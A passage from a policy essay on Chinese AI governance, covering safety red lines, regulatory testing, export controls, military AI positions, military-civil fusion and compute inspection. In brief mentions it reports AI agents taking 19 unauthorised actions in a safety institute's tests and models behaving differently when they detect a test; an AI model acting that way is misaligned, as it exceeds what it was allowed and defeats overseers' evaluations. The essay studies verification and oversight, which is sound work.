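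Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that included a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, a similar group asked governments to agree on red lines that other countries could verify. A wider international group published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) in July 2026, and its priorities include assessing the risk of losing control and building secure facilities for testing models.

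Policy scholars from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Xiao suggests joint discussions of how to test AI for safety. Sun is more cautious and expects mistrust and the difficulty of verification to hold back progress on anything involving nuclear weapons. The participants cannot commit China to anything, but they have worked out ideas that the two governments could use in their own AI talks.

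### What the state, the public and foreigners can see

The Chinese state gets the most information about the safety of Chinese AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's safety and file details with the cyberspace regulator. TC260, a national standards committee, described the tests in February 2024. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

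TC260 listed 31 risks for these tests, starting with political content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company can pass by showing that its chatbot avoids forbidden text, without testing whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that China still imposes only "modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models that companies build their services on. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, another consultancy, expects more testing of models' abilities before release.

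The public sees less than the regulator, which publishes the names of the services it has registered but not their test results. Anyone can read the frameworks and download the open models, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company that found something alarming in its tests fixed it or released the model anyway.

Foreign inspectors would face legal barriers as well. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not formally secret but could cause harm if leaked. The definition is vague enough that an engineer could not be sure it was legal to answer an inspector's question. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

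China also enforces its objections to foreign investigators in commercial cases. On 19 August 2026 its justice ministry ruled that the European Union had improperly extended its jurisdiction into China while investigating the online retailer JD.com under EU rules on foreign subsidies, according to a weekly bulletin on trade measures from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). The case did not involve AI or state secrets, but it suggests that China would resist inspectors who came without its agreement.

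These laws leave the government to decide whether to allow inspections. The Data Security Law lets the authorities handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined, and China has lawfully admitted hundreds of chemical inspections. But a Chinese company that wanted to show a foreign institute its training records could not safely do so on its own, and officials who wanted to withhold something could cite a legal reason, as they did when they cited privacy law over Covid-19 patients' data.

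### Commerce, diplomacy and safety

Sceptics think China's openness in AI has little to do with safety. Webster lists several commercial reasons for releasing weights. A successful release attracts investors and talented staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Releasing weights also suits companies short of chips, since users run the model on their own hardware. Cheap open models also undercut American ones, which Chinese leaders may welcome after years of chip controls.

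Schaefer sees an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. China also has a diplomatic motive. Zheng (2026) reported in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that China used "open source" and "inclusive AI" at the Shanghai conference to argue for its own vision of global governance. These motives explain the releases well, so the releases could stop if they no longer served these purposes.

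In the summer of 2026, China began to consider restricting foreign access to its top AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported meetings on the subject with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48 of 2026* proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering large models, AI agents and computing clusters. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before exporting and state who will receive the technology, where, and for what purpose.

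The proposal leaves a lot of room for open releases. It exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said in an interview published by CCTV News (2026) that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, so companies could proceed almost as soon as they applied. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to Yicai (2026).

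So far the controls have mainly given the government advance notice. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models without doing so. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposed controls do not cover people who use a model over the internet while it stays on the company's servers. Beijing could therefore cut off the supply without losing foreign customers. If Chinese companies offered their models only that way, foreign testers would lose the access that makes open weights so useful to them.

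The best reply to the sceptics is that Chinese regulators have also acted at home, where they have no foreign audience to impress, for example through the filing rules. The government's October proposal would also ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code. The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion on when AI providers are liable for harm. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, according to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

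This is good evidence that China's safety policy is more than show. It is less useful for predicting whether China would accept foreign inspectors, because each of these measures gives more power over AI to Chinese officials or courts, and none to foreigners. The party seems comfortable with openness as long as it decides what others see. This pattern, like China's record on chemical inspections, fits one-party rule better than it fits an inherited habit of secrecy.

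### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China wants to host the main international body for AI. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's aim as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil and Serbia.

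Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua that by 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation was not yet fully running. A foreign ministry spokesperson said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and on helping developing countries build their AI abilities. This would make it more like a development agency than an inspectorate such as the OPCW.

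In 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected the new body to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It may eventually do so. TC260 now describes it as a platform for aligning countries' rules and technical standards. But Schaefer calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and won't take it seriously until its membership is broader. The United States would find an inspectorate based in Shanghai as hard to trust as China would find an American one.

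### "Proof, not promises"

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) makes the strongest recent Chinese case for checking AI. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote it in August, shortly after Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its tests.

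Anthropic first released its powerful Mythos model only to selected institutions, and Dong argues that this sort of access follows political alliances more closely than safety records. Outsiders also learn little about who assessed the model. China therefore cannot separate American safety standards from American commercial interests. But Dong accepts that the United States has equally good reason to doubt China, since a safety pledge "without external verification offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". American officials could raise the same objection to China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

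Dong thinks the two countries should start cooperating before they trust each other, though many people conclude that trust should come first. During the Cold War, rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong proposes similar checks for AI. Before a release, independent testers would run repeatable tests for abilities such as writing attack code and deceiving people. After the release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something had happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

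This differs from China's approach to weapons in space, where it wanted a ban first and verification later. Like the tamper-proof processor, it also addresses the weaker-side argument quite well, in effect using mathematics to provide managed access.

Producing a cryptographic proof about a large model's work takes far more computing than the work itself. A proof can also show that a particular model passed a particular test, but not that the test was any good. Dong recognises that countries would still argue over red lines and test data, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test, so Dong wants checks to be continuous and jointly designed.

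Dong writes as a scholar, not for the government, and Xi's speech a month earlier did not ask for anything like this. Dong also doesn't say whether Chinese companies should let foreigners test their models before release, which would be a bigger step than publishing the weights afterwards. Testers can examine only the systems a developer gives them, so inspectors would still have to track a company's chips to find a model it had kept hidden.

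## Military AI: stated principles and undisclosed programmes

China publishes much less about its military AI than about its civilian models, and it does not release the software that runs its combat drones. But since 2016 its diplomats have often described how armed forces should use AI, mostly in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 members and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

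### The ban China proposed in 2018

The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In December 2016 China supported a binding agreement on their use, like the convention's protocol on blinding lasers. Lawfare, an American national security website, found no such support in China's position paper of April 2018. But a few days later, on 13 April, China's delegates said they wanted to negotiate a ban on "the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

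The delegates stressed that the ban would cover only use, so a country could still develop and store any number of the weapons. According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The proposed ban would have allowed this contest.

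China also proposed a definition in 2018, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes. It lists five features, and China repeated them almost word for word in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Each feature leaves something out:

| Feature | What it means | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Software that picks targets for other weapons |
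| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone that a pilot steers to the area before it picks a target |
| Impossible to stop | Nobody can end the operation once it has begun | Any weapon with an abort command, even if nobody has time to use it |
| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | A weapon programmed to attack only tanks |
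| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and gains abilities that people did not expect | A weapon whose software stays fixed after training |

The lethality requirement leaves out much of the AI that armed forces already use, such as targeting systems that carry no explosives. Israel and the United States have used these systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The requirement for indiscriminate killing adds little, because existing law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that taught itself new behaviour.

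China would ban a weapon only if it had all five features, so a designer can avoid the ban by removing any one of them. For example, the ban would not cover the Harpy, a drone that Israel sold to China in the 1990s. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. It is lethal and finds its target without an operator, and if it has no radio link to its crew, nobody can call it off. Even then it has only three of the five features, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

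In the 2022 paper China also described "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. A Harpy without a radio link doesn't meet this definition either, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable, and China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category. The standard for acceptable weapons would be quite strict if it were binding, but China wants each country to choose its own measures for meeting it.

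China favours a narrow ban, arguing that a general one could weaken countries' legitimate defences and limit peaceful uses of the technology. A narrow ban might also be easier to agree, and governments could widen it later. However, Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's definition leaves out many weapons it is developing, some of which might still break the laws of war, for example by failing to recognise civilians in a crowded area. This seems right, although a narrow definition would suit any country developing these weapons.

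### Principles from 2021 to 2025

In December 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out broader principles in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. The ministry called on countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It wanted people to keep control of weapons, to be able to suspend them at any time, and to bear final responsibility for what the weapons do. It also asked countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which is a complaint about export controls. It proposed no way to verify that countries were following these principles.

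The position paper's demand that people always be able to suspend a weapon is fairly specific, and engineers could test a particular weapon against it if its owner let them. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) is correct in its headline but too harsh in dismissing the paper as "gibberish".

China added a little detail in April 2025, in the foreign ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*. The paper suggested a system for testing military AI according to the risk of each use, but left each country to write its own rules.

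China's State Council Information Office covered military AI in four paragraphs of the November 2025 white paper. It repeated that people must control all relevant weapons, this time "to prevent unauthorized actions". It also promised that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", while adding that China "advances its military intelligence", which here means bringing AI into the armed forces, not spying. The office named no weapon, budget or limit. A country can keep a promise not to race while expanding as fast as it likes, as long as it describes the expansion as meeting its own needs.

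At a summit a few months later, the Chinese delegate Li Chijiang promised that China would "maintain policy transparency" on military AI. China also offers policy transparency about its nuclear weapons.

### Summits and votes

Countries have tried to agree on principles for military AI at three international summits. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, some 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call for responsible use.

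China did not endorse the "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in September 2024, although about 60 of the 100 countries there did. According to GZERO Media (2024), the blueprint included a pledge to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping agreed to much the same principle with President Biden two months later. China may have objected to something else in the blueprint, or may have preferred to make this promise directly to the United States.

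At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration. China and the United States declined. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*. Jin thought that China found phrases like "responsible use" too vague, and that it feared the declaration would preserve the lead of countries that had developed military AI first. Jin added that China was "rapidly catching up" and needed room to develop its own weapons.

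The complaint about vagueness is weak, since China's own principles are just as vague. The point about catching up is more convincing. It resembles the weaker-side argument, except that here the weaker side is resisting limits as well as openness. Jin added that neither country could easily verify compliance with rules on military AI and that each feared the other would cheat. Jin is a journalist, so this is only indirect evidence of the government's reasons.

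China has been similarly cautious at the UN. It was one of eight countries to abstain in November 2023, when a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 (United Nations, 2023). It abstained again in November 2025 on a resolution urging countries to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement. The full Assembly adopted that resolution a month later by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

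China also abstained in December 2025 on a resolution about AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution demanded human control over these systems, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that it urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this, which is the kind of openness China says it prefers. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to theirs.

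| Date | Text | Support | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Hague call to action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | 164 for, 5 against | Abstained | For |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint | About 60 countries | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2025 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | 156 for | Abstained | Against |
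| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 118 for, 9 against | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration | 35 countries | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China did not vote against any of these texts. The United States supported the first three and none of the later ones, so by 2026 China looked the more cooperative of the two.

That was also true in November 2026, when members of the conventional weapons treaty met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the *Guardian* listed China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. Russia led the resistance. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last night the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but by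 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

China's support committed it to little, because Russia was already blocking a binding mandate. Mako also quotes a 2024 statement in which China backed a binding agreement only "when conditions are ripe", which he says means after countries agree on definitions and scope. China uses the same phrase about joining nuclear disarmament talks. If the United States and Russia dropped their objections, China would have to show whether it would accept a definition broader than its own.

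### What outsiders know about the programmes

Official Chinese texts show that the armed forces want AI but give little detail about what AI they already have. China described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" in its 2019 defence white paper, and the 2025 paper confirms that work on it continues.

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed unmanned combat aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater drones. Foreign analysts could estimate their size and guess at their range from photographs, but they could not see whether a drone chooses its own targets, because that depends on its software. Claims based on the parade that China already has fully autonomous weapons in service are therefore inferences.

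Research papers show what Chinese military scientists are trying to do. In June 2024, researchers including some from the army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. They had built it from Llama, an open-weight model made by the American company Meta. The paper is good evidence of interest in language models, but does not show that any unit uses the tool. Similarly, the air force's swarm contest in 2018 is good evidence of interest in swarms, but does not show that any unit uses them.

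The United States publishes more than China. The Pentagon first issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition covers the Harpy and is much broader than China's definition of the weapons it would ban.

But the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. It required that they allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review if the military need was urgent. The United States has also been wary of international definitions. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017)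 argued that the Geneva talks should identify the weapons' characteristics rather than negotiate a definition.

Americans can therefore ask their government whether it followed a known procedure, while China has published only principles. The United States also reveals more about its capabilities. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, whereas China publishes its defence spending under three broad headings. But the Pentagon does not publish the reviews, so foreigners cannot confirm that it follows its directive, and it can change the directive without asking other countries. Mako makes a similar point about countries' own legal reviews of new weapons. China reveals very little about its reviews, and the other major powers reveal little more.

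### A Chinese explanation

The fullest recent explanation of the Chinese view is *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a 2026 brief by Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai. He writes that Beijing sees less danger in new technologies than in the "unilateralism of specific countries", meaning mainly the United States. His examples include the American satellite internet network Starlink and American plans to disable missiles before launch, for instance through cyberattacks.

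If AI helps the United States find Chinese missiles or disrupt the orders to launch them, it threatens China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, even if humans make every decision. This explains why China asks major powers not to seek absolute advantage, as well as to keep AI under human control. China also has a military reason to hide how it uses AI in nuclear command, since an attacker could use the details to feed the system false data.

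Jiang also reports that some Chinese experts think the no-first-use pledge reduces the danger from AI at its source. A state that will only retaliate can keep its command system simpler and has more time to decide, so it has less reason to rely on a machine. This argument is strong when applied to the way China traditionally kept its nuclear forces, but weaker now that China seems to be preparing to launch on warning, because its leaders would then want software that could interpret sensor data quickly.

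Jiang, who is broadly sympathetic to China's position, goes further than the government in his proposals. He wants China and the United States to compare what each means by human control, to consider promising not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command systems, and to explore a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. The ban could begin in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait. Neither country is known to have such a weapon, so both could accept the ban without giving up much. Jiang admits that his measures "fall far short" of verifiable assurances. He also gives a reason for more openness about capabilities when he writes that scholars know little about how far any country's armed forces use AI, and need to know this to work out what human control means.

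### Is human control like no-first-use?

China's promise to keep AI weapons under human control resembles its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Both restrict how China uses weapons but not how many it builds, and a foreign government can't easily tell whether China would keep either promise in a war.

Foreign governments have some evidence about China's no-first-use pledge. They can look for signs that China stores its warheads away from its missiles, and they can study whether its missile units practise striking first. Human control of weapons is harder to observe, because a software update could allow a drone that had needed an operator's permission to choose its own targets. Intelligence agencies could listen for the operator's radio link or take apart a crashed drone. But a link does not prove that an operator is using it, and software found on a drone may have been switched off.

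China would also risk less embarrassment by breaking its promise on human control than by breaking its no-first-use pledge, because the violation would be harder to notice. Everyone would know if China used a nuclear weapon, and in most cases they would know who had struck first. But only the unit that launched a drone might know if it killed someone without an operator's approval.

It is also less clear what would break a pledge of human control than a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because human control comes in degrees. The *Guardian* report summarised by Bot Mutiny cites media investigations that found the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If ten people shared that work, each would have 36 seconds per decision. A government could call this human control, but a critic could reasonably say that the operators were only approving what the machine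 had chosen. China has not said how much time or information an operator needs.

The promise is most believable for nuclear weapons because it matches what China's leaders want anyway. The State Council Information Office describes nuclear command in its white paper as "highly centralized" under the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces. Leaders who guard that authority closely are unlikely to want a machine to launch a missile without their approval, although they might rely too heavily on its advice.

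China's battlefield interests, however, favour autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a swarm may have to react faster than people can. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would expect heavy jamming, so each would have a strong reason to let its drones choose their own targets. Each would also have little chance of finding out whether the other had done so first.

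## Military-civil fusion and the problem of inspecting civilian AI alone

China and the United States would probably find it easiest to agree on limits for civilian AI alone, since neither wants foreign inspectors near its weapons. Such an agreement would work only if inspectors could tell civilian AI from military AI. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to blur that distinction by joining civilian and military technology, firms and research.

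### Origins of the policy

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the military and civilian sectors since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates the present policy to 2007, under Hu Jintao. Deng mainly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi Jinping also wants the armed forces to draw on civilian companies and universities. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the party set up a central commission to run it, with Xi as chairman. The Central Military Commission and the agency that oversees the defence industry did much of the detailed work, and provinces added their own offices and industrial parks.

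Military-civil fusion concentrates on new technologies such as AI and robotics. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that American advantage in these technologies is "neither assured nor unassailable".

Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues don't know why. One likely reason is that the United States began to cite the phrase when it restricted visas and exports. McFaul and colleagues find that the government's aims for the defence sector haven't changed, and the practice continues. One company that sells AI-based war games to the military has its offices in Beijing's Zhongguancun Military-Civil Fusion Industrial Park.

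### What the procurement notices show

The best public evidence of how far fusion reaches into AI comes from notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, announces who has won its contracts. McFaul and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They counted anything that helps the PLA develop or use AI or autonomous systems, including language models, drones and logistics software. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts:

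| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Companies that reported no state ownership made up 72% of these suppliers but received only about a quarter of the money. McFaul and colleagues relied on the companies' own reports and expect that many have informal or hidden ties to the state. The most successful of these companies, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners were reportedly iFlytek executives.

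Some of the universities are well known abroad. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Tsinghua scholars also hold the unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution, and one of these scholars, Dong Ting, has argued for verifying AI safety. This overlap shows how hard it would be to classify a Chinese institution as either civilian or military, though it doesn't make the scholars' proposals insincere.

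Open notices leave out classified contracts, which probably include the most sensitive work. More than a quarter of the notices gave no price, and the rest totaled only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The sample is also missing notices from the first four months of 2023. For the comparable months, May to December, the number rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but the two studies used different methods, so comparing them is a poor guide to how fast the total has grown.

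These notices show what the PLA bought, but not whether it worked. Later CSET research covers the PLA's requests, which over three years included drone swarms, deepfake tools and ship-tracking systems, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

### The leading developers and the military

The evidence about the companies that make China's best models is thinner. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation that drew on PLA procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of these records. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's (Z.ai's) GLM models for an office network. In May 2026 it sought comments on a project to write software and build AI agents with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, running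 on a military network with no internet connection. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise hacking, to support "intelligent attack".

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The records also do not show that any of the developers helped the PLA. All these companies release open-weight models, which others can run without the developer's help. Airbnb told the same investigators that it runs its own version of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese developer. A PLA unit could also run Qwen in Beijing without telling Alibaba.

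The committees reported a more direct link at Zhipu. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, the US export blacklist (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The two Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts, so they had a strong incentive to publish their best evidence, although the report also has a classified annex.

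The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it says support China's military. On 8 June 2026 it added Alibaba and Baidu to the list, which already included Tencent, another of China's AI champions (The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military*, 2026). The list has grown to 188 companies (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*, 2026). Alibaba and Baidu both strongly rejected the label (Liu, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, 2026), and Alibaba threatened legal action (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026).

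Being on an American list is weak evidence by itself. In 2021 a US judge blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi because the Pentagon had so little evidence, and the Pentagon then removed the company. Diplomacy also affects the lists. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi. The United States later banned DeepSeek from its civilian agencies, which the Chinese government criticised (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026).

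### Does fusion work?

Some specialists think Washington overestimates the policy. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, accepted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military, but thought American officials often misunderstood fusion. For example, the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it actively participated in fusion, but could produce little evidence of harm.

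The policy has also struggled to meet its own goals. Private companies have long found it very hard to win Chinese defence contracts, and McFaul and colleagues say reforms meant to open up the market have had "mixed success". State companies still face little competition for major weapons. One of the first known exceptions is Sichuan Tengden, a private company that sold the PLA's missile force a complete combat drone. Purges have since weakened the offices that approve and supervise military purchases.

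The CSET data shows that private companies can now win AI contracts, but mostly small ones. It doesn't show that fusion caused this, since China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway. On the whole the sceptics seem right that fusion is a patchy effort and that most Chinese AI companies are not arms of the military.

The inefficiency of military-civil fusion matters less for inspections than for sanctions. Even if the policy produces disappointing drones, it can still lead to a military computing job running on a commercial company's chips, and one such job is enough to create a problem for an inspector.

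### One data centre with two customers

Suppose an agreement limits civilian training but exempts military training, and a Chinese cloud company owns a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. The company uses the chips to train a public chatbot for 12 hours a day and a planning model for the PLA for the other 12. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, training each model takes about 5 × 10^24 operations over 30 days.

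Inspectors could begin by counting the chips. From the count, they could work out the most computing the two customers could have done between them, but not who the customers were. The only military secret this would expose is an upper limit on how much compute the PLA gets from the building.

Inspectors would learn more from power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second stretches while the chip worked with 17 open-weight models and ran 25 jobs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws power differently when it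 updates the model's parameters.

In the shared data centre, the probe would show training by day and by night, but it could not show which model was for the PLA, because both jobs are training. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip, and inspectors would need access to the hardware to fit a probe.

The probe might also reveal too much. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its parameters, so a military would have reason to fear a very sensitive probe. A cruder probe might be safer, and the classifier worked almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256 of their measurements, although they did not test whether this would stop a spy from recovering the model.

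Workload records would show that each customer had used 150,000 chip-days in the month, and accurate records would name the PLA as one of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests asking customers to declare what a job is for, comparing their declarations with technical data and following up doubtful cases. That could catch a customer who describes training as something else, but not one who describes a military model as civilian. To confirm what the night job was, inspectors would have to re-run parts of it with the PLA's code and data, which might include war plans or recordings of enemy radars.

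Inspectors would learn nothing about the planning model by testing the chatbot. If they tested the planning model itself, they would probably learn its purpose, the wars the PLA expects to fight and the mistakes the model makes, which no armed force would willingly show a rival.

The inspectors can't ignore the night shift either, because the company might use it to keep training the chatbot. The training run that Scher and colleagues want to ban would take 29,000 chip-days. At 5,000 chip-days a night, the company could finish it in six nights.

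The PLA may not need a night shift at all. Suppose it downloads DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and trains it further on 100 million tokens of military documents:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 operations

That is about 15 hours of work for one H100. The model is too large for one chip's memory, but a few dozen chips could do the job in under an hour. The procurement records fit this pattern quite well, since the PLA has been asking for commercial models that it can run and adapt on its own isolated networks. In that case, the civilian data centre does the compute-intensive training openly, and the military adapts the model elsewhere, on too few chips for anyone to notice.

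### The same problem in the United States

Inspectors would face much the same difficulty in American data centres. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together these ceilings are higher than the disclosed value of every Chinese notice in CSET's two-year sample, although the Pentagon may spend less than the ceilings and the sample leaves out secret contracts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion since December 2022. Meta has let American defence agencies use its Llama models since 2024.

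A *Wall Street Journal* story reports that both militaries have tried to draw on private companies and universities, but that the PLA has done so more systematically. The story bases this on the CSET data, which covers only Chinese procurement and so can't show which military has been more systematic.

American and Chinese companies differ more clearly in what they can refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon retaliated by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, but the dispute was public. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese developer that turned down the PLA would probably not announce it.

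Both China and the United States use civilian AI for military purposes. The United States might find it easier to separate military from civilian work, because Amazon and Microsoft already keep classified government computing in isolated data centres. China presents a particular difficulty because outsiders learn less about where the boundary lies, and its government has spent years trying to remove it.

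### Limiting compute whatever its use

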